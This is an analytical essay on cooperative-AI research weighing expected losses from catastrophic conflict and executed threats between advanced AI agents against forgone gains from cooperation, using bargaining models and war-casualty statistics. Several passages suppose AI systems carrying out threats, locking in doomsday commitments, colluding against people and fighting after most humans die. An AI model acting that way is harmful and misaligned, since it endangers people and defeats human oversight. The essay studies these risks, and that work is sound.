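# Do the losses from catastrophic AI conflict outweigh the forgone gains from cooperation?

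## The claim that avoiding conflict matters most, and who makes it

Cooperative AI research studies how AI systems, and the people and organisations they act for, can find arrangements that leave all of them better off. Some researchers in the field give priority to preventing catastrophic conflict, by which they mean a war between powerful agents, or the carrying out of threats between them, on a scale that permanently removes much of the future's value or makes it negative. They think the losses from such an event could be greater than ordinary gains from cooperation could ever make up for. If so, keeping advanced AI systems from fighting should come before helping them to trade and coordinate. But if these researchers are wrong, focusing on unlikely wars could mean losing a great deal of value from deals that never happen.

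Suppose two AI systems, A and B, act for rival states that both want a large region of space, with its energy and raw materials. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 2026) describes how such a dispute might go. Each agent tells the other what it demands and what it will do if the talks fail. If the demands are compatible, the agents split the resource. If not, each agent takes its outside option, which could be to leave the resource alone or to start a conflict. When threats are included, the dispute can end in four ways. The numbers in this example are invented.

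| Outcome | Payoff to A | Payoff to B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B agree and develop the region together | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| They go separate ways | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| They fight | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| B makes a threat, A refuses, B carries it out | −360 | 20 | −340 |

### The notions behind the comparison

A payoff is a number for how well an outcome serves an agent's goals. Zero means the agent finds the outcome neither better nor worse than nothing, so A would give up a lot to avoid −360. A high payoff for an AI system may or may not be good for people, depending on the system's goals. Adding the two columns together is also a moral choice.

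The natural baseline is the outcome where the agents go their separate ways, since they then neither help nor harm each other. Compared with that, agreement would add 40 to the sum, which is the gain lost if they miss a deal. War would subtract 50, and carrying out the threat would subtract 400.

How much each of these outcomes matters also depends on how often it happens. Expected value accounts for this by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Suppose that of every 100 such negotiations, 20 end with the agents going separate ways, 2 in war and 2 in an executed threat. The average loss per negotiation is then 0.20 × 40 = 8 from missed deals, 0.02 × 50 = 1 from wars, and 0.02 × 400 = 8 from executed threats. Conflict causes slightly more expected loss than missed cooperation, 9 against 8, and executed threats account for 8 of the 9. If both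 kinds of conflict were half as frequent, their expected loss would fall to 4.5, and missed cooperation would be worse.

An outcome is Pareto-efficient when no change could make one agent better off without making another worse off. Agreement is the only efficient outcome in the table. An agreement to split the gains 70–30 would also be efficient, since the test doesn't measure fairness. It also doesn't measure how far an outcome falls short of efficiency, so going separate ways and carrying out the threat both simply fail, even though the first is mildly disappointing and the second is a disaster.

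A bargaining failure occurs when agents reach no agreement although some agreement would have been better for all of them. War usually fits this description. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, explains why with an example borrowed from the political scientist Robert Powell. Countries X and Y dispute a territory worth *d* to either of them. X would win a war with probability *p*, and fighting would cause each country losses worth *c*. War is therefore worth *pd* − *c* to X and (1 − *p*)*d* − *c* to Y. Suppose both countries trust a simulator in which X wins with the same probability *p*. They can run one simulated war and give the territory to the winner, which is worth *pd* to X and (1 − *p*)*d* to Y. With *d* = 100, *p* = 0.6 and *c* = 20, a real war is worth 40 to X and 20 to Y, while the simulated war is worth 60 and 40 because neither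 country suffers the losses from fighting.

The loser of the simulated war might still attack. To prevent this, the countries need credible commitment, which means binding their future conduct in a way others can rely on. Advanced AI systems may be much better at this than people are, for instance because they could hand a decision to a successor program whose instructions the other side can inspect. That would allow deals that mistrust now blocks, but it would also create new ways to fail. DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, imagines two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource. Verification takes time, so both may lock in the demand before either sees that the other has done the same. The demands then add up to 120%, and neither successor can back down.

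A darker example in the same agenda concerns two agents negotiating over the values of a new, more powerful system. A's program demands half the say no matter what, while B's demands 80% and triggers a doomsday device if A refuses, so when the two programs run together, the device goes off. This is an executed threat, meaning harm that an agent carries out because the target did not meet its demand. By then, B gains nothing from it. Clifton notes that a threatener must spend resources to cause the harm and may also face retaliation or legal action, so executing threats is wasteful in much the way war is.

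The last notion, s-risk, comes from ethics and means a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. Suffering is the standard example of disvalue, which is something that makes the world worse than if nothing were there. A lifeless region of space has neither value nor disvalue. War can leave a region lifeless, but a threat that is carried out can fill it with whatever the target most wanted to prevent. For people who care above all about suffering, that difference may settle whether the losses from conflict outweigh the forgone gains from cooperation.

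### How the claim took shape

The claim comes mainly from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group where both Clifton and DiGiovanni have worked. Its mission is to reduce s-risks from powerful AI, and its *Research* page gives its goal as addressing "worst-case risks". A group with that mission will almost inevitably look at conflict first, though this isn't evidence that the group is mistaken.

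The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013) treats compromise mainly as an opportunity, because agents with different values who compete for power may each do better, in expectation, by settling than by fighting for everything. Threats became more prominent in the discussion a few years later. According to the Center's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in 2016 while working there, and Tobias Baumann published the first post about them in 2017. A surrogate goal is an extra goal, such as keeping a harmless button unpressed, that a designer gives an AI system so that threats target it instead of what the designer cares about.

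In January 2020, Clifton turned these interests into a research agenda. Its stated purpose is to prevent catastrophic failures of cooperation among transformative AI systems, meaning those that bring about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Clifton writes that losses from bargaining inefficiencies "may massively increase" with the capabilities of the actors involved.

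The claim that greater capabilities could lead to larger inefficiencies is plausible, but it is weaker than the claim that avoiding conflict matters most. An inefficiency is any shortfall from what the agents could have had together, so missed deals count as well as wars. In Powell's example, greater capabilities could raise *c*, the cost of fighting, but they could equally raise *d*, the value of the thing in dispute, and with it the value of whatever the two sides could build if they cooperated. Growing inefficiencies would therefore suggest high stakes both for avoiding conflict and for achieving cooperation.

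The games that Clifton uses as illustrations also include both kinds of failure. In Stag Hunt, two hunters get 3 each if they hunt a stag together and 1 each if both go after smaller prey alone, so failure means a forgone gain. In Chicken, two drivers race towards each other. They get 0 each if both swerve, and if neither does, they crash and get −10 each. Payoffs from different games share no common scale, so the −10 is not an estimate of any real loss. Both failures are called "cooperation failure", but the word "catastrophic" in the agenda's purpose gives priority to failures like the crash.

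Clifton considers it preferable at first sight, for reducing cooperation failures, if the arrival of transformative AI leaves a single dominant actor, because that actor would have nobody left to fight, though the agenda adds that the full analysis is probably less simple. Someone more worried about forgone gains would first ask what is lost when there are no longer independent powers to trade with one another. The two concerns also conflict over commitment. Clifton credits enforceable contracts with large gains from trade in human history, but also points out that the law does not normally let people make threats credible by arranging to be locked up if they fail to carry them out. How freely AI systems should be able to bind themselves depends partly on whether the gains from trade outweigh the harm from more credible threats.

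Clifton was more explicit about priorities in a later overview of this work for the Center on Long-Term Risk. The Center considers cases in which agents deliberately cause great suffering to be among the largest s-risks in expectation. Clifton assumed that catastrophic conflict is likely enough to warrant concern, and acknowledged that "some very smart people disagree". Clifton also conceded that work on avoiding such conflict is more clearly important for "downside-focused" views, which give special weight to reducing suffering, than for other views that care about the long-run future. Clifton's reasons for concern on those other views were that conflict could threaten humanity's survival, directly or by making other dangers worse, and that it could waste so many resources that civilisation falls well short of its potential.

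In 2022 researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk examined when technical work on AI conflict could make a difference. They assumed that the expected losses were high enough to be worth thinking about, and said they would not argue for this. They too remarked that the case seemed stronger for people who prioritize s-risks. The Center's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (2024) gave great power conflicts and "AI flash wars" as examples of what failed negotiations could lead to.

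The April 2026 agenda still rests on the size of the stakes. It centres on safe Pareto improvements, which are changes in how agents bargain that leave all of them better off however they would have bargained otherwise. DiGiovanni thinks AIs advanced enough to cause a catastrophe will probably adopt such methods without outside help, but argues for working on them anyway because this is not overwhelmingly likely and the conflicts they could prevent have "large stakes". This is expected-value reasoning, in which a modest probability that AIs won't adopt the methods is multiplied by a very large loss. DiGiovanni gives no figure for either. The research has meanwhile moved on to present-day systems. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) presents four methods for getting a language model to react to threats against a surrogate goal as it would to threats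 against the real one.

Researchers outside the Center also worry about threats. *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, from the research group Forethought, says that if threats aren't prevented, the future could easily lose much of its value, "or even end up worse than nothing". The same passage lists other ways the future could fall short, including a concentration of power or a tyrannical majority that prevents trade. It does not rank the danger from threats against the danger of prevented trade.

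### Agendas that do not put conflict first

Most of the wider field has a broader aim than avoiding conflict. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) define cooperative AI as AI research that tries to help individuals, human or machine, find ways to improve their joint welfare. They define a cooperative opportunity as a situation in which agents may be able to achieve joint gains or avoid joint losses, and give neither priority. Their list of global problems with stakes in the trillions of dollars or millions of lives includes nuclear war and disarmament alongside climate change, global commerce and pandemic preparedness.

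Dafoe and colleagues also give a reason to expect opportunities for cooperation nearly everywhere. There are 144 distinct games with two players and two options each, if we record only how each player ranks the four outcomes. In the overwhelming majority, the players have at least some interest in common, so there is usually something to gain by dealing with each other and something to lose by failing to. The count doesn't measure how large either amount is. Dafoe and colleagues also warn that some of the skills that help agents cooperate are close to the skills that help them coerce. Research aimed at the gains could therefore make the threats worse, and whether that risk is acceptable depends again on the relative sizes of the gains and losses.

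*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of systems with many AI agents into three kinds, without ranking any above the others. These are miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to work together; conflict, where agents with different goals fail to work together; and collusion, where agents cooperate although people do not want them to, as when pricing programs keep prices high. The paper defines conflict unusually broadly, as any outcome that is not Pareto-efficient among agents whose interests partly overlap and partly clash. This includes wars, lawsuits and the overfishing of a lake. In the table above, A and B would be in conflict if they merely went separate ways.

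Hammond and colleagues note that other writers use the word "conflict" more narrowly. The survey's broader definition suits its purpose, but it covers both catastrophic conflict and forgone gains from cooperation, so anyone using it has to separate the two before stating the claim that avoiding catastrophic conflict matters most. The survey also leaves aside almost entirely the potential benefits of advanced multi-agent systems, so it doesn't compare the risks with the gains.

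The Cooperative AI Foundation, which published the survey, describes its mission as improving the cooperative intelligence of advanced AI "for the benefit of all". Its 2026 call for research proposals, *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*, lists conflict alongside collusion, destabilising dynamics and security weaknesses. The call names both Clifton's agenda and the paper by Dafoe and colleagues as forerunners. People who disagree about whether avoiding conflict matters most can evidently share a field, and much of its funding, without settling the question.

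### The asymmetry claim in three premises

The asymmetry claim holds that expected losses from catastrophic conflict between advanced agents exceed the expected gains forgone when they merely fail to cooperate. It concerns size alone. The Center on Long-Term Risk has also suggested that preventing catastrophic conflict may be easier than securing everything else one might want from AI, and that few people work on it. Those are reasons for choosing a research topic, and they could hold even if the asymmetry claim were false. The claim itself needs three premises:

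1. A catastrophic conflict costs far more than a missed deal.
2. Catastrophic conflict is not so much rarer than missed cooperation that its rarity cancels out its greater cost.
3. Cooperative gains elsewhere cannot make up for the loss.

The premises about the severity and rarity of conflict have to be assessed together. Let *L* be the loss from a catastrophic conflict and *G* the gain forgone in a typical missed deal, and let *q* and *m* be the probabilities of each in a given encounter. Conflict matters more when *qL* > *mG*, or equivalently when *L*/*G* > *m*/*q*. If agents miss deals a thousand times as often as they fall into catastrophic conflict, the loss from a conflict has to be more than a thousand times the gain forgone in a typical missed deal. Showing that conflict matters more therefore requires at least a rough estimate of both ratios, in addition to evidence that wars are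 terrible.

The premise about gains elsewhere concerns the whole future, not just one encounter. Advanced agents may deal with one another a vast number of times, usually with little risk of war, and small forgone gains across all those dealings could add up to more than the loss from one catastrophe. There are two different reasons to think they would not. A catastrophic conflict might destroy the future in which those dealings would have happened, or some harms might be so bad that no realistic amount of good elsewhere outweighs them. The first reason is a prediction about how far the damage would spread and how long it would last, while the second is a moral view that many people reject.

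Published agendas mostly assume these premises. On the losses from conflict, they offer striking examples and the expectation that stakes grow with capability, but they don't estimate how much would be forgone if equally capable agents missed a deal. On rarity, they give reasons why intelligent agents might still fight. These reasons show that the probability of conflict is above zero, but not how it compares with the probability of missed cooperation. Gains elsewhere get the least attention. The closest the agendas come to discussing them is Clifton's concession that the case for putting conflict first is clearer on some moral views than on others.

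## What counts as a loss and what counts as a forgone gain

A loss is how much worse an outcome is than some baseline, and a forgone gain is how much better than that baseline it could have been. The size of each depends on the baseline chosen. Political scientists who study war often compare it only with a peaceful settlement, and in that comparison the loss from conflict and the gain from cooperation are the same quantity.

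### Fearon's bargaining range

The standard model comes from Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. Two states, A and B, dispute a territory that they could divide. A gets a share *x*, B gets the rest, 1 − *x*, and each values its share in proportion to its size. If they fight, A takes everything with probability *p* and otherwise gets nothing, and the fighting costs them *cA* and *cB*. The rest is arithmetic:

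1. War is worth *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 − *cA* to A, which comes to *p* − *cA*.
2. By the same reasoning, war is worth 1 − *p* − *cB* to B.
3. A does better with a peaceful split whenever *x* > *p* − *cA*.
4. B does better whenever 1 − *x* > 1 − *p* − *cB*, which rearranges to *x* < *p* + *cB*.

Every split between *p* − *cA* and *p* + *cB* is therefore better than war for both sides. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. Its width is *cA* + *cB*, the combined cost of fighting. The width does not depend on the chance of winning, which affects who gets the better deal but not how much the two sides save by making a deal.

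In Fearon's illustration, two players can split $100 or pay $20 each to fight for all of it with even odds. Fighting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. Each player's share can therefore range from $30 to $70, and the $40 width of that range equals their combined cost of fighting. If fighting cost $80 each, war would be worth −$30 to each player, so even a player who got nothing from a split would be better off than in a war. The surplus from peace would then be $160, which is more than the prize.

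The result assumes that there is one true probability that A would win, that neither side likes to gamble, and that the prize is divisible. Fearon thought that an indivisible prize could in principle leave no range, but doubted that this happens often, since rivals can pay each other or draw lots, as Mafia families apparently did with construction contracts. Powell (2006) showed that the range exists even when the prize is indivisible. Wars still happen, mostly because the sides hide what they know or cannot trust each other to keep a deal.

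The same $40 counts as a gain from cooperation if the baseline is war, and as a loss from war if the baseline is peace. The asymmetry claim compares the loss from conflict with the gain forgone when agents fail to cooperate but do not fight. In this model agents either agree or fight, so the claim cannot be stated.

Adding a peaceful status quo to the model does not help much. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein uses a version in which A already holds a share *q* and war destroys a proportion *d* of the whole. With even odds and *d* = 0.2, war is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to each side. If *q* = 0.3, A would rather fight than keep the status quo, and B, who holds 0.7, stands to lose 0.3. They could avoid war by raising A's share to between 0.4 and 0.6. But the two shares add up to 1 in every peaceful outcome, including the status quo. The two sides can redistribute resources but can't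 create more by cooperating, so there is no gain for them to forgo.

### A level between war and cooperation

Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that under today's laws, humans and advanced AI systems with conflicting goals would probably end up in large-scale conflict, even though it would leave everyone worse off. They propose preventing this by giving AI systems certain legal rights. In an earlier version of the article, they explain why: "cooperative trade generates immense value, while violence destroys it." If trade adds value and violence removes it, there must be a level of value in between, the no-dealings baseline, where the parties have nothing to do with each other.

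Suppose full cooperation between two agents is worth 100 in total, no dealings 60, war 20 and executed threats −200. These figures are invented, and later comparisons use them too. Relative to no dealings, the forgone gain is 40, the loss from war is also 40, and the loss from executed threats is 260. The next table shows the results from three other starting points. One is the status quo, which we assume includes a little trade and is worth 75.

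| Outcome | Total value | From no dealings (60) | From war (20) | From the status quo (75) | From the best feasible outcome (100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation | 100 | +40 | +80 | +25 | 0 |
| No dealings | 60 | 0 | +40 | −15 | −40 |
| War | 20 | −40 | 0 | −55 | −80 |
| Executed threats | −200 | −260 | −220 | −275 | −300 |

Each starting point gives some odd results. Measured from the status quo, breaking off trade counts as a loss of 15 even though nobody has attacked anybody. Measured from the best feasible outcome, there are only shortfalls and no gains, and war looks twice as bad as a missed deal instead of equally bad.

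The choice of baseline can reverse the verdict on the asymmetry claim. Leaving threats aside, suppose that of every 100 encounters, 50 end in full cooperation, 30 in no dealings and 20 in war. Measured from the no-dealings baseline, forgone gains from missed deals average 0.30 × 40 = 12 per encounter and losses from war average 0.20 × 40 = 8, so missed cooperation is worse. Measured from the best feasible outcome, missed deals still account for 12, but wars account for 0.20 × 80 = 16, so conflict is worse. The results differ because the second calculation also counts, for each war, the 40 that the agents would have missed by keeping apart. The first calculation fits the asymmetry claim better, because the claim is about how much worse it is to fight than merely to fail to cooperate.

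The choice of baseline matters less for practical decisions, because anyone choosing between particular measures needs only the differences between outcomes. A measure that turns one war in every hundred encounters into full cooperation adds 0.8 per encounter from any starting point in the table. Turning that war into no dealings adds 0.4, and so does turning one case of no dealings in every hundred encounters into full cooperation. The baseline does matter for general claims about which kind of failure is worse.

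In bargaining theory, the baseline is the disagreement point, which is what the agents get if they reach no agreement. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) notes that theorists commonly set this point to zero. That is convenient, but zero can stand for either war or living apart in peace. The meaning is clear in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), where the players are civilisations in causally separate universes that may still care about what happens in one another's. If they strike no bargain, each pursues its own values, and none can invade another. For agents within reach of each other, pursuing their own values may mean attacking, in which case the disagreement point is war.

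Philosophers who try to ground morality in bargaining disagree about a similar question. David Gauthier measured the benefits of cooperation against what would have happened if the parties had never met. *Getting the Baseline Right* (2016) argues for measuring against what happens if they meet and fail to agree, and says the difference between the two baselines is often "a matter of life and death". In the example, it is the difference between 60 and 20 if failed talks lead to war. The no-agreement baseline probably better predicts which deals the agents will accept, since it reflects what they can expect if they refuse. But it creates the same problem for the asymmetry claim as Fearon's model does, because failing to agree and fighting are again the same event.

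The no-dealings baseline is also weak because it has to assume some division of whatever both agents want. If A had never met B, A might have taken the whole disputed region, and B might have done the same without A, but they can't both have it. The baseline therefore has to be a case where both are present and leave each other alone, and the figure of 60 depends on an assumed division. Where nobody yet holds the resource, as with unclaimed regions of space, people could reasonably disagree about what each agent would have in the baseline.

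### The cap on destruction

If a war destroyed everything the agents had, the total would fall from 60 to 0. However advanced the weapons, destruction alone can't cause a loss larger than the baseline, because nothing would be left to destroy.

A forgone gain has no such cap. If full cooperation were worth 150 instead of 100, the agents would forgo 90 by missing a deal, which is more than they would lose in total destruction. In general, let *N* be the value of no dealings and *C* the value of full cooperation. The agents forgo *C* − *N* if they miss a deal and lose at most *N* if they are destroyed. One missed deal is therefore worse than one war of annihilation when *C* is more than twice *N*.

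Created disvalue, meaning bad things such as suffering that would not otherwise have existed, isn't capped by the baseline either. Of the 260 lost to executed threats in the example, only 60 could be the destruction of good things, and the other 200 is created disvalue. The resources and ingenuity of the agent carrying out the threat limit how much it can create.

How much this matters for the asymmetry claim depends on how often each outcome occurs. With the original figures, the loss from a war of annihilation is 60 and the forgone gain from a missed deal is 40. Destruction alone supports the claim only if missed deals are less than 1.5 times as common as wars of annihilation. The loss from an executed threat is 6.5 times the forgone gain from a missed deal, so executed threats could be considerably rarer and still support the claim.

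The cap can be much higher than it looks. A quarrel over one deal may grow into a war that destroys everything both agents own and much that belongs to others. *N* then includes everything destroyed and whatever it would have produced, while the forgone gain is only that of the one deal. For the same reason, the costs of war can exceed the prize in Fearon's model but not in Goldstein's, where war can destroy only part of the prize.

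The cap also depends on how much good the baseline contains, not on its net total. If the 60 consisted of 80 units of good and 20 of bad, a war that destroyed only the good would leave −20, a loss of 80. If the baseline contained more bad than good, destroying all of it would be an improvement, at least by the arithmetic.

### Some hard cases

Measured against the baseline, a crash in Chicken counts as a loss, even though it looks like a failure to cooperate. In the version Clifton uses, the drivers' payoffs total 0 if both swerve, and also if only one does, because that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. Two drivers who never met would presumably also get 0 in total. Cooperation therefore produces no surplus, and a crash, at −10 each, is a pure loss of 20.

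The Prisoner's Dilemma is harder to classify. Each agent does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both cooperated. If defecting means keeping goods one had promised to deliver, mutual defection leaves both agents with what they started with, and the failure is a forgone gain. If it means attacking, as in the model of Salib and Goldstein, the failure is a loss. The same payoffs fit both cases, so one can't tell from the payoffs alone which kind of failure they describe. On the figures above, a remedy that took humans and AI systems from war to trade would add 80, half from avoiding war and half from trade. People who disagree about the asymmetry claim could support that remedy equally.

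*When would AGIs engage in conflict?* mentions a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma with a third move, "punish", which leaves the other agent worse off than under mutual defection. If defecting means refusing to trade, this game has the three levels that the asymmetry claim needs: a gain from trade, no trade, and a loss from punishment. When the agents are programs that can read each other's code, an agent might choose a program that always defects over one that cooperates with other cooperators, because it suspects that its counterpart punishes cooperators. Fear of a loss would then cause a forgone gain. Clifton considers this scenario implausible but not impossible.

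When an agent gives in to extortion, it suffers a loss, but the combined total does not fall. Suppose A and B would have 30 each if they had no dealings, and A hands over 20 because B threatens something worse. A now has 10 and B has 50, which still adds up to 60 because the transfer destroys nothing. The outcome may seem unjust, and it may encourage B to try again, but the total falls only if a later target refuses and B carries out the threat.

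Extortion can be hard to distinguish from trade. Suppose B plans a shipyard that is worth 5 to B but will cost A 15 by spoiling the view from A's telescopes, and A pays B 10 not to build it. Elhauge (2016), in *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings*, proposes a test for the law of duress and blackmail: a threat is contrived if the threatened act would not have happened had no threat been possible. If B would have built the shipyard anyway, it belongs in the baseline. The payment then leaves both agents 5 better off, and the deal creates a surplus of 10. If B drew up the plans only to get paid, the baseline contains no shipyard and the payment only transfers 10 from A to B. An observer needs to know what B would have done otherwise to tell which case applies.

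In a cold war the agents neither trade nor fight, but they do arm. If arming uses up 15 in total, they end up with 45 instead of 60. The 15 is a loss, because they would not have spent it if neither had the other to fear, but it is not a loss from catastrophic conflict, because nobody has gone to war or carried out a threat. They have also forgone the 40 from cooperation. Taking this status quo as the baseline would make a later war look less harmful than it was. Measured from 45, a war that brings the total down to 20 appears to destroy only 25, because the agents had already used up the other 15 preparing for it.

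### Units without a natural zero

All these totals assume that the value of an outcome can be added up across agents. Utility, the usual scale for payoffs, doesn't by itself allow this, because its zero and unit are conventions. Fearon gives each state a utility of 0 for getting nothing and 1 for getting everything, but any two numbers would have worked as long as the second was larger.

For a single agent, or a single person judging the outcomes, the ratio between two distances is still meaningful because it determines which gambles they should accept. Someone for whom the forgone gain and the loss from war are both 40 should be indifferent between no dealings for certain and an even chance of full cooperation or war. If the bad outcome is instead an executed threat, with a loss of 260, the same person should refuse the gamble unless the chance of cooperation is above 260/300, or about 87%.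 Adding 200 to the value of every outcome would change none of these choices, but it would put executed threats at 0 and war at 220, and the cap on destruction would no longer make sense. The cap needs a zero that stands for a world with nothing good or bad in it, and where an outcome lies relative to that zero is a moral judgement.

When we add across agents, the totals also depend on how we scale each agent's utility. Suppose A forgoes 30 and B forgoes 10 if they miss a deal, while A loses 10 and B loses 30 if they go to war. Both totals are 40. If we double the numbers on A's scale, which represents A's preferences equally well, the total is 70 for the missed deal and 50 for the war. Doubling B's numbers instead gives 50 and 70. Bargaining theory can often avoid this problem. For instance, the Nash bargaining solution picks the agreement that maximises the product of the agents' gains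 over the disagreement point, and as *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* notes, changing the scale doesn't affect it. But the asymmetry claim compares sums, so anyone who makes it needs some rate of exchange between the agents' utilities.

The comparison can also depend on how many agents we count. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* gives an example in which three players divide a surplus and two of them have identical goals. The Nash solution gives two thirds of the surplus to the shared goal, while a rival solution gives it half. A simple sum of utilities has a cruder version of the same problem, because an AI system that copied itself would double the weight of its goals.

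### Costly by whose lights

Clifton calls a conflict costly if all the agents involved would prefer some other outcome. An outsider would usually classify conflicts the same way, but might not if an agent is purely spiteful or unforgiving. A purely spiteful agent acts as if its goal were to minimise another agent's utility, and an unforgiving one would rather punish its counterpart indefinitely than accept a settlement it dislikes. Clifton thinks it quite unlikely that an agent would lose literally nothing from a conflict, but milder versions of these preferences also make war more attractive.

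In Fearon's $100 example, suppose A dislikes each dollar that B gets half as much as it likes a dollar of its own. The least A will accept then rises from $30 to about $43, while B will still concede up to $70, so the range of splits that both prefer to war shrinks from $40 to about $27. If A cared only about how little B ends up with, it would hold out for more than $70, and no split would be better than war for both. The war would then be efficient by the agents' own preferences, but anyone else would still count the $40 it destroyed as a loss.

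Gains to AI systems can also differ from gains to people. Two AI systems might reach a deal that serves both systems' goals but is worth nothing to people, or one that harms people because the systems have agreed to work against them. If such a deal failed, people would lose nothing and might be better off.

So comparing losses with forgone gains requires two sets of numbers. The agents' own payoffs help predict whether they will trade, keep apart or fight. The values of whoever is assessing the asymmetry claim determine how much each outcome matters, and the totals of 100, 60, 20 and −200 belong to this second set. If the assessor places no value on the agents' goals, the asymmetry claim becomes easier to defend in one respect, because the forgone gains shrink towards nothing while a war could still devastate cities. But the assessor would also lose nothing in a war that destroyed only the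 agents and their projects.

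## How much a war between advanced AI systems could destroy

Nobody has yet observed a war between advanced AI systems, so any estimate of how much one would destroy has to start from wars between people. Economists and political scientists have studied those wars in some detail, but they mostly measure output and deaths, which leaves out much of what people lose.

### What a typical war costs

In *The Price of War*, Federle, Meier and colleagues (2026) find that a war of average intensity reduces output in the country where it is fought to nearly 10% below its pre-war trend after about four years. Output is still about 5% below trend eight years after the war begins, and full recovery takes about twelve years, even though half of the wars lasted two years or less. The paper uses 150 years of economic data for 60 countries and identifies where each war took place, battle by battle for wars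 between states. It measures intensity by casualties, including the wounded, the missing and prisoners, as a share of the country's pre-war population. In a war of average intensity, that share is 2%.

Economic slumps can cause wars as well as result from them. Federle and colleagues found rising inflation and slowing growth before civil and colonial wars, but no such pattern before wars between states. They also looked up the motives for each interstate war and found that short-term economic aims were important in only six. When they used only the other interstate wars, the estimates stayed close to those for the full sample.

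The damage was fairly local. Countries that sent troops to fight elsewhere lost no output on average, presumably because military spending made up for disrupted trade. Close trading partners of the country where the fighting took place lost about 2%, and countries that had negligible trade with it and didn't border it were mostly unaffected.

If an average war steadily lowers output to 10% below trend over four years, and output recovers steadily over the next eight, the total shortfall is roughly half of 12 × 10%, or 60% of one year's output. Ignoring growth, that is 0.6% of what the country produces in a century and 0.06% of what it produces in a thousand years. Output doesn't include the deaths themselves, and it can rise in wartime while people's lives get worse. Still, a war that does no more lasting damage than this is far from a catastrophic conflict.

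### A few wars cause most of the deaths

The damage varies enormously from war to war. In wars between states, casualties averaged 3.5% of the local population, but the median was 0.26%. In an earlier working paper limited to large interstate wars, Federle and colleagues estimated that output fell by 30%.

Deaths vary even more. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, studied 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. The median war killed 7,900 soldiers in battle, according to Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, while the Second World War killed 16.6 million. Above about 7,000 deaths, the sizes of these wars fit a power law, in which the probability of a war with *x* deaths is proportional to *x*^−α. Clauset estimates α at 1.53. It takes only a little arithmetic to see why this makes averages unreliable:

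1. Adding up the probabilities of all wars larger than *x* gives a total proportional to *x*^(1 − α), which here is *x*^−0.53.
2. Wars at least ten times as large are therefore 10^0.53, or about 3.4, times as rare.
3. They also kill ten times as many people, so each tenfold band of sizes adds about three times as many deaths as the band below it.

The contributions never start to shrink, so the average has no limit. The same holds whenever α is below 2. In practice, the average of any historical record depends mostly on whether it includes one of the largest events. Clauset illustrates this with human height. If heights in the United States followed a power law with the same average as now, 180 million Americans would be 17 cm tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Anyone measuring Americans in random order would get a badly wrong average until they measured that one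 person.

A war can't kill more people than there are, so the true average death toll must be finite. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, tried to estimate it from 565 conflicts over the past two thousand years, with death tolls scaled up to today's population. They stretched the scale so that the death of everyone on Earth lay at infinity, fitted a standard curve for extreme events, and converted the result back. Among conflicts with at least 145,000 deaths after the population adjustment, the average toll was 17.7 million in the record but 36.9 million on the fitted curve. With other thresholds, the average from the curve was roughly two to three times the recorded one.

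Averaging the losses from past wars probably underestimates the expected loss from war. The size of the underestimate depends on wars larger than any on record, and correcting for it assumes that the curve fitted to past wars also holds for those larger ones. The deadliest conflict in the data, the wars of China's Three Kingdoms period, killed about 19% of the world's population.

### Whether the curve reaches extinction

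Clare and Martin (2022), in *How bad could a war get?*, discuss extrapolating from a power law that the political scientist Bear Braumoeller fitted to battle deaths. On that curve, any given war has a 1 in 200 chance of becoming twice as deadly as the Second World War and a 3 in 10,000 chance of killing 8 billion people. If a new war breaks out every two years, the chance of an extinction-level war by 2100 is about 1.2%.

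Clare and Martin had doubts about this method. They found seven works that fitted a power law to battle deaths, but only two had tried other curves, and both found that some of those also fitted the data. The curve might also bend downwards at some point for wars larger than the Second World War. Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, objected that people would be unlikely to keep fighting once 90% of them were dead. The political scientists Cioffi-Revilla and Midlarsky have suggested that public pressure for peace grows as a war draws in more of the population, and that enormous wars become too complicated to manage. All three limits would probably be weaker for AI systems, which need not answer to the public, could manage far more complicated operations and might go on fighting after most people had died.

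In *Can a conflict cause human extinction?*, Grilo (2024) thinks the chance is astronomically low. Grilo looked at the share of the world's population killed by conflicts in each year from 1400 to 2000. Above about 0.1%, deadlier years become rare much faster than the milder years would suggest. A power law fitted to roughly the deadlier half of the years gives an annual extinction risk of about 0.01%, close to an earlier estimate by Clare. A power law fitted to only the 32 deadliest years gives about 1 in 110 billion. Grilo prefers the second figure because the deadliest years are the most relevant to extinction.

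Two fits to the same data thus differ by a factor of more than ten million. When Grilo fitted 111 types of curve to the deadliest tenth of the years, most gave a risk of zero, but a few gave around 5% per year. Grilo rejects the 5% because, at that rate, humanity would almost certainly not have survived the six centuries. Historians recorded perhaps 4% of conflict deaths around 1400, so Grilo had to scale up the early figures using what the compiler of the data called little better than a wild guess. A critic commenting on Grilo's similar earlier essay, *Can a war cause human extinction?*, objected that researchers rarely count deaths by year instead of by war, and that a war across several continents was impossible before the 1900s.

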